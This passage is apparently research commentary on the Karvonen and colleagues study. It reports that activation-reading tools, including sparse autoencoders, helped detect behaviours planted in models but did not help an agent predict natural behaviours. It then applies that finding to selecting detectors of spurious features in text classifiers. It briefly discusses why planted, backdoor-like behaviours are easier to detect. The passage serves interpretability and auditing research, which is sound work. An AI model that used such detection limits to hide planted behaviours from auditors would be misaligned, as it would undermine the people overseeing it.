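An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether particular edits would change such behaviour. The agent always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use one of three kinds of tool that read the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. All three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here, even after another model optimised the prompts and settings overnight.

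Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to detect because they often show up in the activations as a concept that has no place in the conversation. A natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt itself, and the tools rarely reveal how that feature is connected to the behaviour. Most spurious features in text classifiers are also part of the input, such as a word or a tone, so a detector chosen for its success with planted behaviours could work less well on them.

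The result is limited because the agent had to judge causes that someone else had proposed, and a tool that is poor at this might still suggest good candidates. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that it would, because Claude Opus could guess the causes in four published success stories from a description of the behaviour alone, but they looked at only those four.

Their method also offers a partial substitute for an answer key. Each investigation costs $1 to $2 and measures the effects of its edits, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. Researchers could do the same for text classifiers by running many detectors on many ordinary classifiers, testing all the candidates with edits, and recording which detector proposed each confirmed feature. This would produce the kind of table that a selector needs.

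Such a table would leave out every bias that no detector proposed, so it would overstate the share that each detector finds. This matters less for selection, because choosing between two detectors requires knowing only which finds more. The harder problem is that the edits work better for some bias types than for others. A language model can delete a word cleanly, but it often changes other things when it alters the tone. More word biases than style biases would therefore pass the test, and a selector trained on the results would learn to favour detectors of word bias.
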